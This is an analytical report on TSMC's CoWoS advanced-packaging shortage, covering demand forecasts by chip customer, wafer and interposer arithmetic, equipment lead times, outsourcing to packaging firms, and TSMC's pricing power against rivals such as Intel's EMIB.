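Demand for CoWoS is roughly doubling every year. In June 2026 Morgan Stanley put it at 689,000 wafers for 2025, 1.39 million for 2026 and 2.69 million for 2027, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技. TSMC could process 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating AI chip production. Analysts expect that capacity to reach 130,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 200,000 by the end of 2027. If it climbs steadily, TSMC could process about 1.2 million wafers in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. Demand would exceed TSMC's supply by roughly 15% in 2026 and 35% in 2027, though outside packaging companies (OSATs) could take some of the excess.

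Chip companies are ordering more accelerators, each accelerator takes up more of a wafer, and server CPUs now compete for the same production lines.

### Who takes the capacity

Nvidia is by far the largest customer, but AMD's orders are growing faster.

| Customer | 2025 (Epoch AI) | 2026 (Morgan Stanley) | 2027 (Morgan Stanley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 377,000 wafers, 59% | 780,000, 56% | 1.2 million, 45% |
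| AMD | 55,000, 9% | 130,000, 9% | 530,000, 20% |
| Everyone else | About 33%, including Google at 13% | About 470,000, 34% | About 950,000, 35% |

Nvidia's wafer counts for 2026 and 2027 come from *谁在抢CoWoS？*, a Wallstreetcn article that cites Morgan Stanley. AMD's come from Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027*, which doesn't name the source of its estimates. But its totals match Morgan Stanley's, and Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, attributes the forecast of the same shift to the bank. The last row is the total minus Nvidia's and AMD's wafers.

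Digital Citizen puts Nvidia's 2026 share of CoWoS at 53.4%. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites an earlier DIGITIMES report that Nvidia had booked 800,000–850,000 wafers for 2026, over half of the total, with Broadcom and AMD next.

Morgan Stanley forecasts that demand will grow by 1.3 million wafers between 2026 and 2027, with Nvidia accounting for about 420,000 of the increase, AMD for 400,000 and everyone else for 480,000. Nvidia's share of demand therefore falls even though its demand rises by more than half.

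Broadcom and Google share a row because much of their demand is the same. Broadcom is Google's long-standing partner on the TPU, Google's custom AI chip. Epoch AI counts 81,000 wafers for Google in 2025, while J.P. Morgan counts 96,000 for Broadcom, which may include chips for Meta. Subtracting the other three from Epoch AI's total of 87% for the four largest designers leaves roughly 7% for Amazon that year. A separate Epoch AI summary puts the four at over 90%.

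Nvidia's current orders cover two generations of chips. Blackwell had largely displaced Hopper on the production lines by the end of 2025, when its newest version, the B300, made up 63% of unit sales in Epoch AI's estimates. Wccftech linked the 2026 bookings to the B300's expansion and to preparations for Rubin. Morgan Stanley expects Blackwell and Rubin together to need 910,000 CoWoS-L wafers in 2027, 40% more than in 2026. (快科技 prints this figure as a number of chips, but it only fits the bank's other estimates as wafers.)

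### Larger packages use up more of each wafer

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. A 3.3-reticle interposer takes up about 2,830 square millimetres and a five-reticle interposer about 4,290. By area alone, a wafer could yield at most 24 of the smaller interposer or 16 of the larger.

The true numbers are lower because interposers are rectangular and the wafer is round. Any rectangle that crosses the edge is lost, and the outermost few millimetres are unusable anyway. With a 3 mm rim and square interposers on a regular grid, about 16 of the smaller size fit, or 12 of the larger. Some of those then fail. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of packages survive in CoWoS-S and somewhat fewer in CoWoS-L, and calculates the wafers needed for an order as:

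wafers = packages ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose how many packages each wafer yields, but Blackwell's size allows a reasonable estimate. Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 mm per HBM stack, so the B200's two large dies and eight stacks cover up to 2,700 square millimetres before any gaps, or about 3.1 reticles. That is close to the smaller example and suggests about 16 packages per wafer. Rubin probably needs at least as much area, since it has as much memory as the B300 and the newer HBM4 connections are wider. If Rubin's interposer were five reticles, each wafer would yield 12.

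A small increase in interposer size can sharply reduce the number that fit on a wafer. A square interposer of 5.5 reticles is 10% bigger than one of five reticles, but only nine fit on a wafer in the same kind of grid. At the planned 14 reticles, a wafer would hold two or three. Designers can recover some of the loss by changing the interposer's proportions.

If TSMC's capacity grew from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, an increase of 54%, while every package grew from 3.3 to five reticles, the number of packages would rise by only 15%. If every package grew to 5.5 reticles, the number would fall by 13%. TSMC makes a mix of sizes, so neither will happen exactly, but growth in wafers clearly overstates growth in finished accelerators. Wafer growth is a less misleading guide to total computing power, because a larger package usually holds more processors and memory.

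AMD's MI455X, for example, has 12 HBM stacks, which need about 480 square millimetres more space than the eight on the previous model. The added memory alone takes up over half a reticle.

### CPUs and custom chips

Until recently, server CPUs were a minor part of CoWoS demand. AMD's next server CPU, Venice, is expected to need 50,000 wafers in 2026 and 270,000 in 2027, according to Digital Citizen. That increase accounts for more than half of the growth in AMD's CoWoS demand. The figures for both years work out to 25 processors per wafer, so each Venice uses perhaps two-thirds as much of a wafer as a Blackwell.

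The commercial reason is agentic AI, which carries out tasks in many steps, often by running other software, much of it on CPUs. C.C. Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that agentic AI was making CPUs prominent again in AI data centres and that nearly all CPU designers were TSMC customers.

A large server CPU can benefit from CoWoS even without HBM, probably because it consists of several dies that constantly exchange data. Nvidia's Vera CPU uses CoWoS-R, the version with coarser wiring, and Morgan Stanley expects Vera shipments to nearly double to 5.75 million in 2027. Those CPUs would need more than 100,000 wafers. Nvidia also uses CoWoS-S for its network switch chips, according to *谁在抢CoWoS？*.

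Most custom AI chips need CoWoS because they are accelerators with HBM, like Nvidia's, and more companies are now ordering them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's quarterly volume of its Trainium2 chip rose from 210,000 to 335,000 during 2025. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Amazon has since been sending more designs to TSMC and receiving more 3nm capacity. TrendForce noted that OpenAI is developing its own chip with Broadcom.

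TSMC can't meet all of this demand. It gives AI accelerators priority, so server CPU orders are moving to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). This shift complicates Morgan Stanley's forecast, which predates the article by five months. If many of Venice's 270,000 wafers went to OSATs, TSMC's 2027 shortfall would shrink from about 700,000 wafers to perhaps 450,000, which is still large.

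### Longer tests

A package can't ship until it passes its tests, so a shortage of testing machines can delay deliveries even when there are enough interposers. Expreview puts Blackwell's testing time at four times Hopper's, and Rubin's at seven times Hopper's. If those figures are right, moving from Blackwell to Rubin would require 75% more testing machines for the same number of packages. If Nvidia also made 40% more packages, it would need nearly two and a half times as many machines as it did for Blackwell.

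Longer tests may be limiting output today, but it is unclear by how much. The claim that they are straining capacity comes from anonymous sources in 东方财富网's version of the October report. *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) provides some indirect support, reporting that both companies are investing in suppliers' capacity, with testing among their priorities. But testing and CoWoS use different machines, so buying more testers would relieve this delay without increasing interposer production.

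### Is the demand real?

In a shortage, customers have a reason to order more than they need. A company that wants 100 wafers and expects to receive 70% of its order might ask for 143. It might also place the same order with TSMC and an OSAT, then cancel one. If every customer did this, orders would far exceed actual demand, and the excess would disappear once capacity caught up.

Demand can also be overstated even when no customer inflates its order. Two chip companies may each plan to win the same cloud contract, and both may count the packaging it would require. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are paid to be aggressive. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand.

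TSMC checks demand partly by looking beyond its direct customers. In January 2026 it told analysts that it had repeatedly confirmed AI demand with its customers and the cloud companies that buy from them, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By July it was checking data centres, including their buildings and racks, to make sure that its chips wouldn't end up in storage. In October Wei said that TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies at American data centres, and that the results were good (张's transcript).

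TSMC also takes the cloud companies' spending and finances into account. Even after these adjustments, it found that demand exceeded supply, and it expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). In Yicai's more cautious account of the same call, Wei said the gap was still large but he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded.

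These checks should catch chips ordered for data centres that don't exist or have no electricity. They are less useful for predicting whether a finished data centre will earn enough to justify the next one. TSMC also has an interest in reassuring investors, and most of its October remarks were about chips in general, not packaging.

Wei's most persuasive comment on packaging came in July, when an analyst asked about a competing process from Intel. He said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he welcomed the alternative. He would have little reason to welcome a competitor if TSMC had spare packaging capacity to sell. But wafers are most of TSMC's business, and packaging from another company would help it sell more of them.

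The 2025 data are a reason for some caution about treating all CoWoS as scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter, then 83–86% for the rest of the year as TSMC expanded. Other customers used some of the remainder, but stocks of CoWoS-S built up in the middle of the year while CoWoS-L stayed scarce. A single figure for "CoWoS capacity" can therefore hide a surplus of one version and a shortage of another.

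Some packaged chips also went unsold. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia probably planned to sell them in China once it had export approval, so this stock is better evidence of political risk than of double ordering. AMD's MI325X sold less well than expected.

Forecasts have also changed quickly. In June 2025, DIGITIMES predicted that weakening Nvidia orders would slow the growth of CoWoS capacity in 2026. Within months, it reported that Nvidia had booked more than half of the capacity for 2026.

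The shortage in 2026 nevertheless looks real. TSMC, OSATs and customers are all spending money to address it, and TSMC's inspections make large stockpiles of unused accelerators less likely. The forecast for 2027 is more doubtful, because CoWoS isn't the only scarce input. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* estimates that AI chips will take 86% of TSMC's 3nm wafers in 2027, leaving little for phones and CPUs. HBM is also scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers took 97% of it by value in the last quarter of 2025. A company without enough processor dies or memory can't fill its interposers, so some of the 2.69 million wafers in Morgan Stanley's forecast may be packaging that customers want but couldn't use.

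## Why can packaging capacity not grow faster?

TSMC's CoWoS capacity has already grown roughly tenfold since the end of 2023. Going faster is difficult because machines take six to nine months to arrive and a new plant can take three years to reach full output. Most of the building projects announced in 2026 will therefore add little capacity before 2028.

### Capacity from 2023 to 2028

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, only how fast it is growing. In October 2024, C.C. Wei said that capacity had more than doubled that year and would probably double again in 2025. The wafer figures come from analysts and equipment makers. The fullest set is from equipment makers, who based their figures on what TSMC had told them. DIGITIMES reported these figures in July 2026, and 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) summarises the report.

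| End of year | Wafers per month | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12,000–15,000 | Analysts |
| 2024 | Over 30,000 | Equipment makers |
| 2025 | 70,000 | Equipment makers; Epoch AI estimates 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | Over 130,000 (forecast) | Equipment makers in July, analysts in October |
| 2027 | 200,000 (forecast) | Equipment makers in July, analysts in October |
| 2027 | 240,000–260,000 (forecast) | Optimists in the market, according to DIGITIMES |
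| 2028 | 260,000 (forecast) | TechNews, a Taiwanese site, and Expreview |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 fit Wei's remark about doubling. Equipment makers originally expected 110,000 for 2026, so the current figure is higher than TSMC first planned. TSMC can evidently add about 20,000 wafers a month to its plan when it has a building ready and orders machines early enough.

The source of the 200,000 figure is less clear than the table suggests. In July the equipment makers called it TSMC's target and thought it was probably too low. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributed it to "market chatter". By October it had become an analysts' estimate, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) again presented it as TSMC's target. The analysts may have heard it from the equipment makers, so the October figure doesn't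 necessarily confirm the July one.

The forecasts of 260,000 wafers a month differ mainly in their timing. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises the TechNews story, forecasts that TSMC will reach that level by 2028, up to a year later than the optimistic forecasts from July. If capacity climbed steadily from 130,000 to 260,000 during 2027, TSMC could process about 2.3 million wafers that year instead of 2 million. That would still be about 350,000 short of Morgan Stanley's forecast for demand.

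### What a new line needs

The building is usually the slowest part of adding capacity. It needs a cleanroom, because a speck of dust can ruin a joint between a die and the interposer. HardverFokusz.hu reports that a new plant takes three years to reach full output. Its brief summary names no source, but the estimate is plausible because SPIL started its new plant in August 2026 and won't open even the first phase until 2028.

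TSMC has shortened this stage by reusing a closed display factory in Tainan, which it bought from the panel maker Innolux in 2024 and began converting for packaging. Construction crews at its new sites work in shifts around the clock, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026).

A new line also needs engineers who know the process well enough to adjust bonding temperatures, underfill flow and wafer grinding until nearly every package works. The people best able to do this are already running TSMC's existing lines, so moving them to a new plant can slow production on the lines they leave.

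A packaging line needs a steady supply of materials, including underfill, moulding compound and substrates. Changing a material can alter how much a package bends when heated, so TSMC can't freely swap one supplier's product for another's during a shortage.

Finally, customers have to approve packages from the new line, and they want evidence that the joints will survive years of heating and cooling in a data centre. One standard reliability test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, nearly six weeks, and a failure can mean changing the process and starting again. A copy of an existing line should pass more easily than a new process, but its first packages still need testing.

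Higher yields can't replace new production lines. In May, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* the same yield that TSMC's Jun He gave in August. If 98% of packages already work, eliminating every remaining fault would raise output by only about 2%.

### The machines

A CoWoS line uses machines like those in an older chip factory to build the interposer, and machines from the packaging industry to assemble the package.

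| Machine | What it does | Leading makers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machine | Prints the interposer's wiring pattern | Canon (Japan), ASML (Netherlands) |
| Etching and plating machines | Cut holes for the vertical connections and fill them with copper | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US) |
| Wet-process machine | Cleans wafers and strips away unwanted material | Grand Process Technology, Scientech (Taiwan) |
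| Die bonder | Places processor dies and HBM stacks on the interposer and joins them to it | ASMPT (Singapore), Besi (Netherlands) |
| Dispenser | Feeds underfill into the gaps beneath the dies | All Ring (Taiwan) |
| Moulding press | Encloses the dies in moulding compound | Towa (Japan) |
| Temporary bonder | Fixes the wafer to a stiff carrier so that it can be thinned safely | EV Group (Austria), SUSS (Germany) |
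| Grinder and saw | Thin the wafer and cut it into modules | Disco (Japan) |
| Inspection machine | Looks for bad bumps, cracks and misplaced dies | Camtek (Israel), Onto Innovation (US) |
| Tester | Checks that the finished package works | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (US) |

These companies may not all supply TSMC's CoWoS lines, but a line needs all ten kinds of machine before it can ship anything. Memory makers also use bonders, grinders and testers to produce HBM, so they compete with TSMC for some of the same machines.

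HardverFokusz.hu reports that bigger chips and extra HBM stacks lower the hourly output of packaging machines. For example, a die bonder has to make 160 placements on a wafer with 16 of Nvidia's B200 packages, each with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. A wafer with 12 larger packages of 16 pieces each needs 192. At the same speed per placement, the bonder would finish 17% fewer wafers and 38% fewer packages an hour. TSMC therefore has to buy more bonders to keep processing the same number of wafers.

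### Did the equipment delay begin in October?

The October report put equipment lead times at six to eight months, up from three to six. The "eight months" in Tom's Hardware's headline is the top of the newer range. None of the accounts gives a date for the earlier range.

DIGITIMES had already reported longer waits in July, when it said machines took at least seven to nine months to ship after being ordered. Taken literally, the July and October reports would mean that waits had become slightly shorter, which is unlikely when chipmakers were competing for delivery slots.

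More likely, the two reports cover different mixes of machines. In July, DIGITIMES quoted suppliers waiting for TSMC's CoWoS orders. The October accounts refer to chip equipment in general, which could include simpler machines with shorter waits. The ranges overlap at seven to eight months, and both reports probably describe the same shortage.

Neither range covers the full wait for extra capacity, because TSMC still has to install the machine, adjust it and run test wafers after delivery. A machine ordered in August 2026 with a lead time of seven to nine months would ship between March and May 2027 and start production later.

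A longer lead time reduces output only if the buyer doesn't order earlier. The October ranges imply that lead times have grown by an average of about two and a half months. If every machine for 2027 arrived that much later than planned, TSMC would process about 160,000 fewer wafers that year, or 8% of the total. This is less than a quarter of the expected gap between demand and TSMC's supply, so late machines can't be the main reason for the shortage.

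At the start of 2026, TSMC gave suppliers a much larger forecast of the equipment it would need in 2027, according to DIGITIMES. On the October earnings call, its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that equipment supply was tight but that TSMC had been preparing with suppliers well in advance (张's transcript).

Despite the forecast, the equipment makers were still waiting in July for TSMC to divide its 2027 orders among them, and they worried that they wouldn't be able to deliver on time. A supplier that doesn't know whether it will sell 20 machines or 60 has good reason not to hire staff or buy parts for 60. TSMC may therefore have caused some of the delay itself.

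### Buying machines without the usual discount

In July, while the orders remained open, the suppliers also feared having to undercut one another to win them. 东方财富网's October story suggests that this didn't happen, at least for the equipment makers it cites, since TSMC reportedly reordered the same machines at unchanged prices without its usual request for a discount.

The suppliers' claim is plausible because negotiating takes time, and a month's delay can cost TSMC more than a discount would save. But the suppliers are anonymous and have an interest in telling other customers that even TSMC no longer gets a discount. They also don't say what TSMC paid for new kinds of machines, which might well cost more than the old ones.

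Equipment prices have not changed, which gives little support to the idea that rising equipment costs are forcing TSMC to charge more for CoWoS. However, TSMC would need more machines for each wafer as packages got larger.

### What TSMC is spending and building

TSMC has enough money to expand faster. It ended September with about $126 billion in cash and securities, and in October it confirmed a 2026 capital budget of $60–64 billion, its highest ever. It expects to spend significantly more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years. TSMC hasn't given a figure for 2027, but forecasts cited by 张 average $75 billion; Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

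Most of this money goes to factories for making chips. In January 2026, when the budget was smaller, TSMC said 10–20% would go to advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined. If the share hasn't changed, these items will get between $6 billion and $13 billion, and CoWoS will get only part of that.

Wei said in October that TSMC would build 13 plants for advanced chips and advanced packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and another five or six abroad. The total of 18 or 19 matches the transcript of his remarks, which has "nearly 20" plants under construction. 张's summary of the same call gives "nearly 25" projects, which may include expansions of existing sites. Wei didn't say how many of the 13 would do packaging, so the total doesn't show how much CoWoS capacity TSMC will add.

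TSMC can add capacity fastest by installing machines in buildings it already has, which will probably provide most of the increase expected in 2027. Plants it had only just begun in late 2026 are unlikely to add much capacity before 2028 and might not reach full output until 2029.

TSMC is also developing a version of CoWoS on rectangular panels, called CoPoS, because large interposers waste so much of a round wafer. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* that TSMC was speeding up this work alongside its CoWoS expansion. Taiwanese press reports describe panels 310 mm on a side. A panel of that size would hold 16 square interposers, each the size of 5.5 reticles, while a wafer holds about nine. But CoPoS can't relieve the present shortage, because it needs new machines and its own round of customer approvals, and volume production is expected in 2028 or later, according to the same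 press reports.

### Sending work to OSATs

OSATs can help sooner because they already have buildings, staff and customers. TSMC's older practice of outsourcing final assembly left its own lines as the bottleneck, so its reported decision to give OSATs more chip-on-wafer work matters more.

Overflow work was increasing by the summer. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that TSMC's partners were adding capacity. By late October the largest packaging firms were full too, according to 三立新聞網, and ASE had just had a record quarter. Being full limits how much more work these firms can take on before their new lines open.

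OSATs also buy many of the same machines as TSMC. If ASE orders 20 bonders to take over work from TSMC, it joins the same queue, and the industry gets no extra bonders. Outsourcing helps most when the OSAT has spare machines or an empty cleanroom, or can move equipment from less profitable work.

Amkor said in 2025 that it expected to start production at its new Arizona campus in early 2028. TSMC already makes advanced chips in the state, and AsiaAI.FYI notes that dies without a local packaging line have to go to Taiwan. Amkor's plant would avoid that trip and add some capacity. New OSAT plants, including Amkor's and SPIL's, could start to make a noticeable difference in 2028. Until then, OSATs probably help most by packaging server CPUs, which frees TSMC's lines for AI accelerators.

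### GlobalFoundries and the interposers

The October news about GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that mostly makes less advanced chips, is confirmed. The company announced on 8 October that it would make silicon interposers for CoWoS at its factory in Malta, New York. Its press release, reposted by Design & Reuse as *GlobalFoundries reaches agreement to establish U.S.-based supply of silicon interposers*, describes a $2 billion agreement with an initial five-year term. The interposers will include trench capacitors.

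Older factories can make interposers because interposers have wiring but no advanced transistors. Liang (2026) explains in *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging* that demand for interposers and trench capacitors is creating a large new market for older production lines.

Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026) reports that volume production of interposers under the deal will begin to ramp up in the first half of 2028. The announcement doesn't cover attaching dies to the interposers, so TSMC or an OSAT will still need enough bonders for that step.

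The agreement would probably also add only a modest number of wafers. Its $2 billion, spread evenly over five years, is $400 million a year. GlobalFoundries earns roughly $3,000 per wafer on average, so at that price TSMC would get about 11,000 interposer wafers a month, or 4% of the 260,000 forecast for 2028. The share could be higher, because the actual price isn't public and the agreement allows for later expansion. Each wafer would also supply more packages if TSMC used it for the small bridges in CoWoS-L.

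### What would run short next?

More packaging capacity helps only if there are enough parts to package, and memory is the part most likely to run short. Chen (2026), in *AI hands foundries pricing power*, expected long shortages of both CoWoS and HBM. If TSMC added 10,000 wafers a month and filled them with packages like the B200, it would need about 1.3 million more HBM stacks every month, or over 15 million memory dies at 12 per stack. Memory makers need new factories and machines of their own to supply them.

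Processor dies are nearly as scarce. Chen reported in September that TSMC was short of 3nm and 2nm capacity as well as CoWoS. TSMC expects a new 3nm factory in Tainan to start volume production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona to follow in the third quarter. Both will take time to reach full output, which will limit the number of dies they add that year. Further 3nm plants in Tainan and Japan are due in 2028.

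Substrates are a less certain risk. Larger packages need larger substrates, usually with more layers, which are harder to make because they bend. On the October earnings call, an analyst listed ABF, the insulating film in most high-end substrates, with HBM and advanced packaging as possible limits on AI chip supply. The glass cloth that stiffens substrates has also been scarce, and one Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of the best grade. But substrate makers have several large factories, and there are more potential suppliers of substrates than of HBM, which has only three major producers.

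If TSMC reaches only 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, packaging may still limit chip output. If it reaches 260,000, HBM or processor dies would probably run out first, and some of the new packaging lines would be short of parts.

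## What lets TSMC charge more, and what holds it back?

A shortage explains the reported CoWoS price rise better than TSMC's costs do. The cost increases TSMC has disclosed come mostly from making chips rather than packaging them, and its margins are close to the highest it has ever reported. Few other companies could take over a very large AI package before 2028. But TSMC earns much more from wafers than from packaging, so it has good reason not to push packaging customers towards a rival.

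### Costs or scarcity?

If TSMC is recovering costs, the price rise should roughly match its added costs, and the customers whose orders cost the most to fill should pay the most. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, should recover only to its old level. If TSMC is charging for scarcity, the rise should be largest where the queue is longest, regardless of what the work costs. Margins should then grow, and prices should weaken once there is enough capacity to meet demand.

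TSMC's costs are rising. Its gross margin fell from 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026 to 66.4% in the third, and it forecast 65–67% for the fourth. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the third-quarter fall to growing shipments of 2nm chips, which earn less while the process is new. These chips rose from 3% of wafer revenue to 8% in one quarter. According to 张's transcript of the October earnings call, TSMC also expects its overseas plants to take nearly two percentage points off its 2026 margin, and three to four points in later years.

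A margin of 66.4% means TSMC has $33.60 of direct costs for every $100 of sales. If overseas plants added $2 to those costs, TSMC could recover the money by raising all its prices 2%, but would need to raise them 6% to keep its margin at 66.4%. That is not far from the 5–10% increase reported for basic wafer prices in 2027. C.C. Wei also said in October that pricing was flexible and would depend on the technology and place of production, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. Costs therefore probably explain a good part of the wafer increases.

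The costs of 2nm production and overseas expansion explain much less of a 10–20% rise for CoWoS, because all of the 2nm costs and most of the overseas costs arise in chip factories. TSMC could recover them through packaging prices only if packaging customers had nowhere else to go, so this explanation also depends on scarcity.

Some of packaging's own costs are rising. Wei said in July that TSMC was buying tools at inflated prices, but the equipment makers quoted in October said it had reordered the same machines at unchanged prices. Both could be right, because Wei was explaining the whole capital budget, most of which goes to chipmaking. Either way, the effect would be small. For example, if direct costs are half the price of CoWoS and machines are a third of those costs, a 10% rise in machine prices would add less than 2% to the price of CoWoS.

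Longer testing is a more plausible reason for the increase. Wei told analysts in July that some products needed so much more testing that testers had run short, which supports the anonymous claims about longer tests. If testing were 5–10% of the packaging bill and Rubin took 75% longer to test than Blackwell, the bill would rise by about 4–8%. That could justify part of the reported increase, but only for chips that take longer to test, and only if the CoWoS price includes testing.

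TSMC's results are good evidence that it doesn't need a CoWoS price rise to stay profitable. Its gross margin rose almost seven points in a year, from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025, despite the new plants and the new process. Yicai reports that net profit grew 68.7% over that year and revenue 50.9%. The results are weaker evidence that TSMC is already charging more because capacity is scarce, since margins can rise without higher prices when full factories spread their fixed costs over more wafers. TSMC credited its second-quarter improvement to fuller factories and lower costs.

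The fourth-quarter forecast can't confirm or rule out the price rise, particularly if it begins in 2027, and even later the rise would be hard to see in TSMC's accounts. Advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025, and TSMC expected a share in the low teens for 2026, according to Statementdog. TSMC's results and forecast imply 2026 revenue of about $176 billion. If packaging were 12% of that, a 10–20% rise would add $2–4 billion a year and lift the overall gross margin by 0.4 to 0.8 points. The true effect would be smaller, because packaging revenue includes more than CoWoS.

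### Is packaging less profitable than wafers?

TSMC doesn't publish a separate margin for packaging. Its managers have said in past years that packaging's margin was below the company average but catching up. On the July call, a Goldman Sachs analyst noted that packaging needs less capital than chipmaking, so it can earn a decent return at a lower margin.

This suggests that TSMC also wants to bring packaging margins into line with the rest of its business. If CoWoS had a gross margin of 60%, a 20% price rise would take it to 66.7%, almost exactly TSMC's current average. Starting from 50%, the same rise would take it only to 58.3%. If so, the shortage still makes the price rise possible, but the price might not come down when the shortage ends.

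### What TSMC's managers have said about prices

In June 2026, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told the BBC "We reflect our value", according to The Next Web's *TSMC does not rule out price rises*. Wei told shareholders he would "like" to raise prices, as memory makers had. Both remarks sound more like pricing by what customers will pay than by cost, although Huang was also answering questions about inflation.

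On TSMC's 16 July earnings call, a J.P. Morgan analyst asked Wei how profitable a foundry should be compared with a memory maker. "The higher, the better, of course," Wei replied, according to TSMC's transcript, but he added that he didn't want to squeeze customers out of the market. He said he would like prices four or five times as high, but customers couldn't survive such a sudden increase. He also said he was "really jealous" of a memory company's 86% gross margin and would be happy with 68%.

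TrendForce fairly presented these remarks as a mixture of joking and restraint, but they are easily compatible with the reported rise. With costs unchanged from the third quarter, TSMC could reach a 68% margin by raising all its prices 5%, but it would have to multiply them by 2.4 to reach 86%. Wei ruled out a fourfold increase, which is little evidence against a 20% one, and he was discussing wafers, not packaging.

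Other accounts put more weight on scarcity. The Culpium report that Wccftech relayed in June described TSMC's wafer price increases as a response to memory makers' increases. The day after the October call, Chen (2026) wrote in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources saw TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly. These sources are anonymous, and some may be customers or suppliers with complaints about TSMC's terms.

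### Why customers can't easily leave

Designers plan an AI chip's dies and package together. The microbumps on each die have to line up with the wiring beneath them, and another company's process may need them in different places or at a different spacing. Moving a finished design to another company can therefore mean changing the die's upper layers, paying for new masks and designing a new substrate. The designers also have to recalculate how the package will bend, cool and receive power. The new version then needs test packages and weeks of reliability tests, followed by approval from the cloud companies that will buy the chip.

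Wei said in July that it takes about five years to go from choosing a manufacturing technology to volume production. He was talking about making chips. Changing only the package should be much quicker, but could still easily take a year or more. Nvidia brings out a new generation about once a year, so it would usually make more sense to choose a different package for a future chip than to move one already in production. A price rise in 2027 would have more influence on where customers package their 2028 and 2029 chips than on current orders.

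Packaging failures give customers another reason to stay with TSMC. If the dies and memory on a module cost five times as much as the packaging, each additional percentage point of failures wastes parts worth 5% of the packaging bill. A competitor that charged 20% less would lose that advantage if its yield were about four points lower. Companies may also dispute who pays when one made the dies and another ruined them during packaging.

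TSMC has the most pricing power in the largest packages. Wei believes that no other company mass-produces them at five reticles. 凤凰网's *良率99% 台积电5.5倍光罩CoWoS封装技术量产* (2026) says the 5.5-reticle version holds 12 HBM4 stacks, and reports yields of 99% on some products. Designers who need that much memory in one package have very little choice of supplier, though those with smaller chips have more, as the server CPUs moving to OSATs show. If the price rise reflects scarcity, it should be steeper for large CoWoS-L packages than for small ones.

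### Intel's EMIB

Intel offers the most serious alternative for large AI chips. Its process, EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge), connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate. CoWoS-L puts similar bridges in an interposer. EMIB has no interposer, so it avoids most of the area limits of a round wafer. But its substrate is harder to make, and good substrates may run short too.

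Intel has produced EMIB packages in volume since 2017, mostly for its own processors, and named Amazon as a packaging customer in 2021. A newer version, EMIB-T, has vertical connections through the bridges, which help deliver power to HBM. In 2025, Intel planned that by the following year it would fit more than eight reticles of silicon and 12 HBM stacks into a package measuring 120 mm by 120 mm. If Wei is right, Intel wasn't making anything that large in volume by October 2026. EMIB and CoWoS sizes aren't strictly comparable, though, because EMIB has no interposer to measure.

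According to press reports since late 2025, Google plans to use EMIB for a TPU due in 2027. Liu (2026), in *TSMC welcomes EMIB relief as MediaTek pressure eases*, connects Wei's friendly July comments to MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that helps Google design some of its TPUs. MediaTek depends on TSMC for wafers, so it had reason to worry about taking packaging elsewhere. An order from Google would matter because other designers could then judge EMIB by a large accelerator from outside Intel.

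Two weeks after Wei's welcoming comments, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly develops EMIB-like packaging to counter Intel* that TSMC was working on a package modelled on Intel's. In October, Wei said the company did not intend to leave business opportunities to others. The simplest reading is that TSMC is glad of Intel's help while its own lines are full, but wants the work back afterwards.

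### ASE, Amkor, Samsung and Powertech

ASE's closest process is FOCoS-Bridge, which connects dies through silicon bridges in a layer of polymer and copper, much like CoWoS-L. ASE has shown a 78 by 70 mm package with two processors and eight HBM stacks. The package used two separate modules of about 1.7 reticles each, which are easier to make than one interposer of the same total size. AMD is the best-known potential customer for ASE's new lines. ASE has plenty of experience and is expanding, but for now its most likely large orders are for server CPUs.

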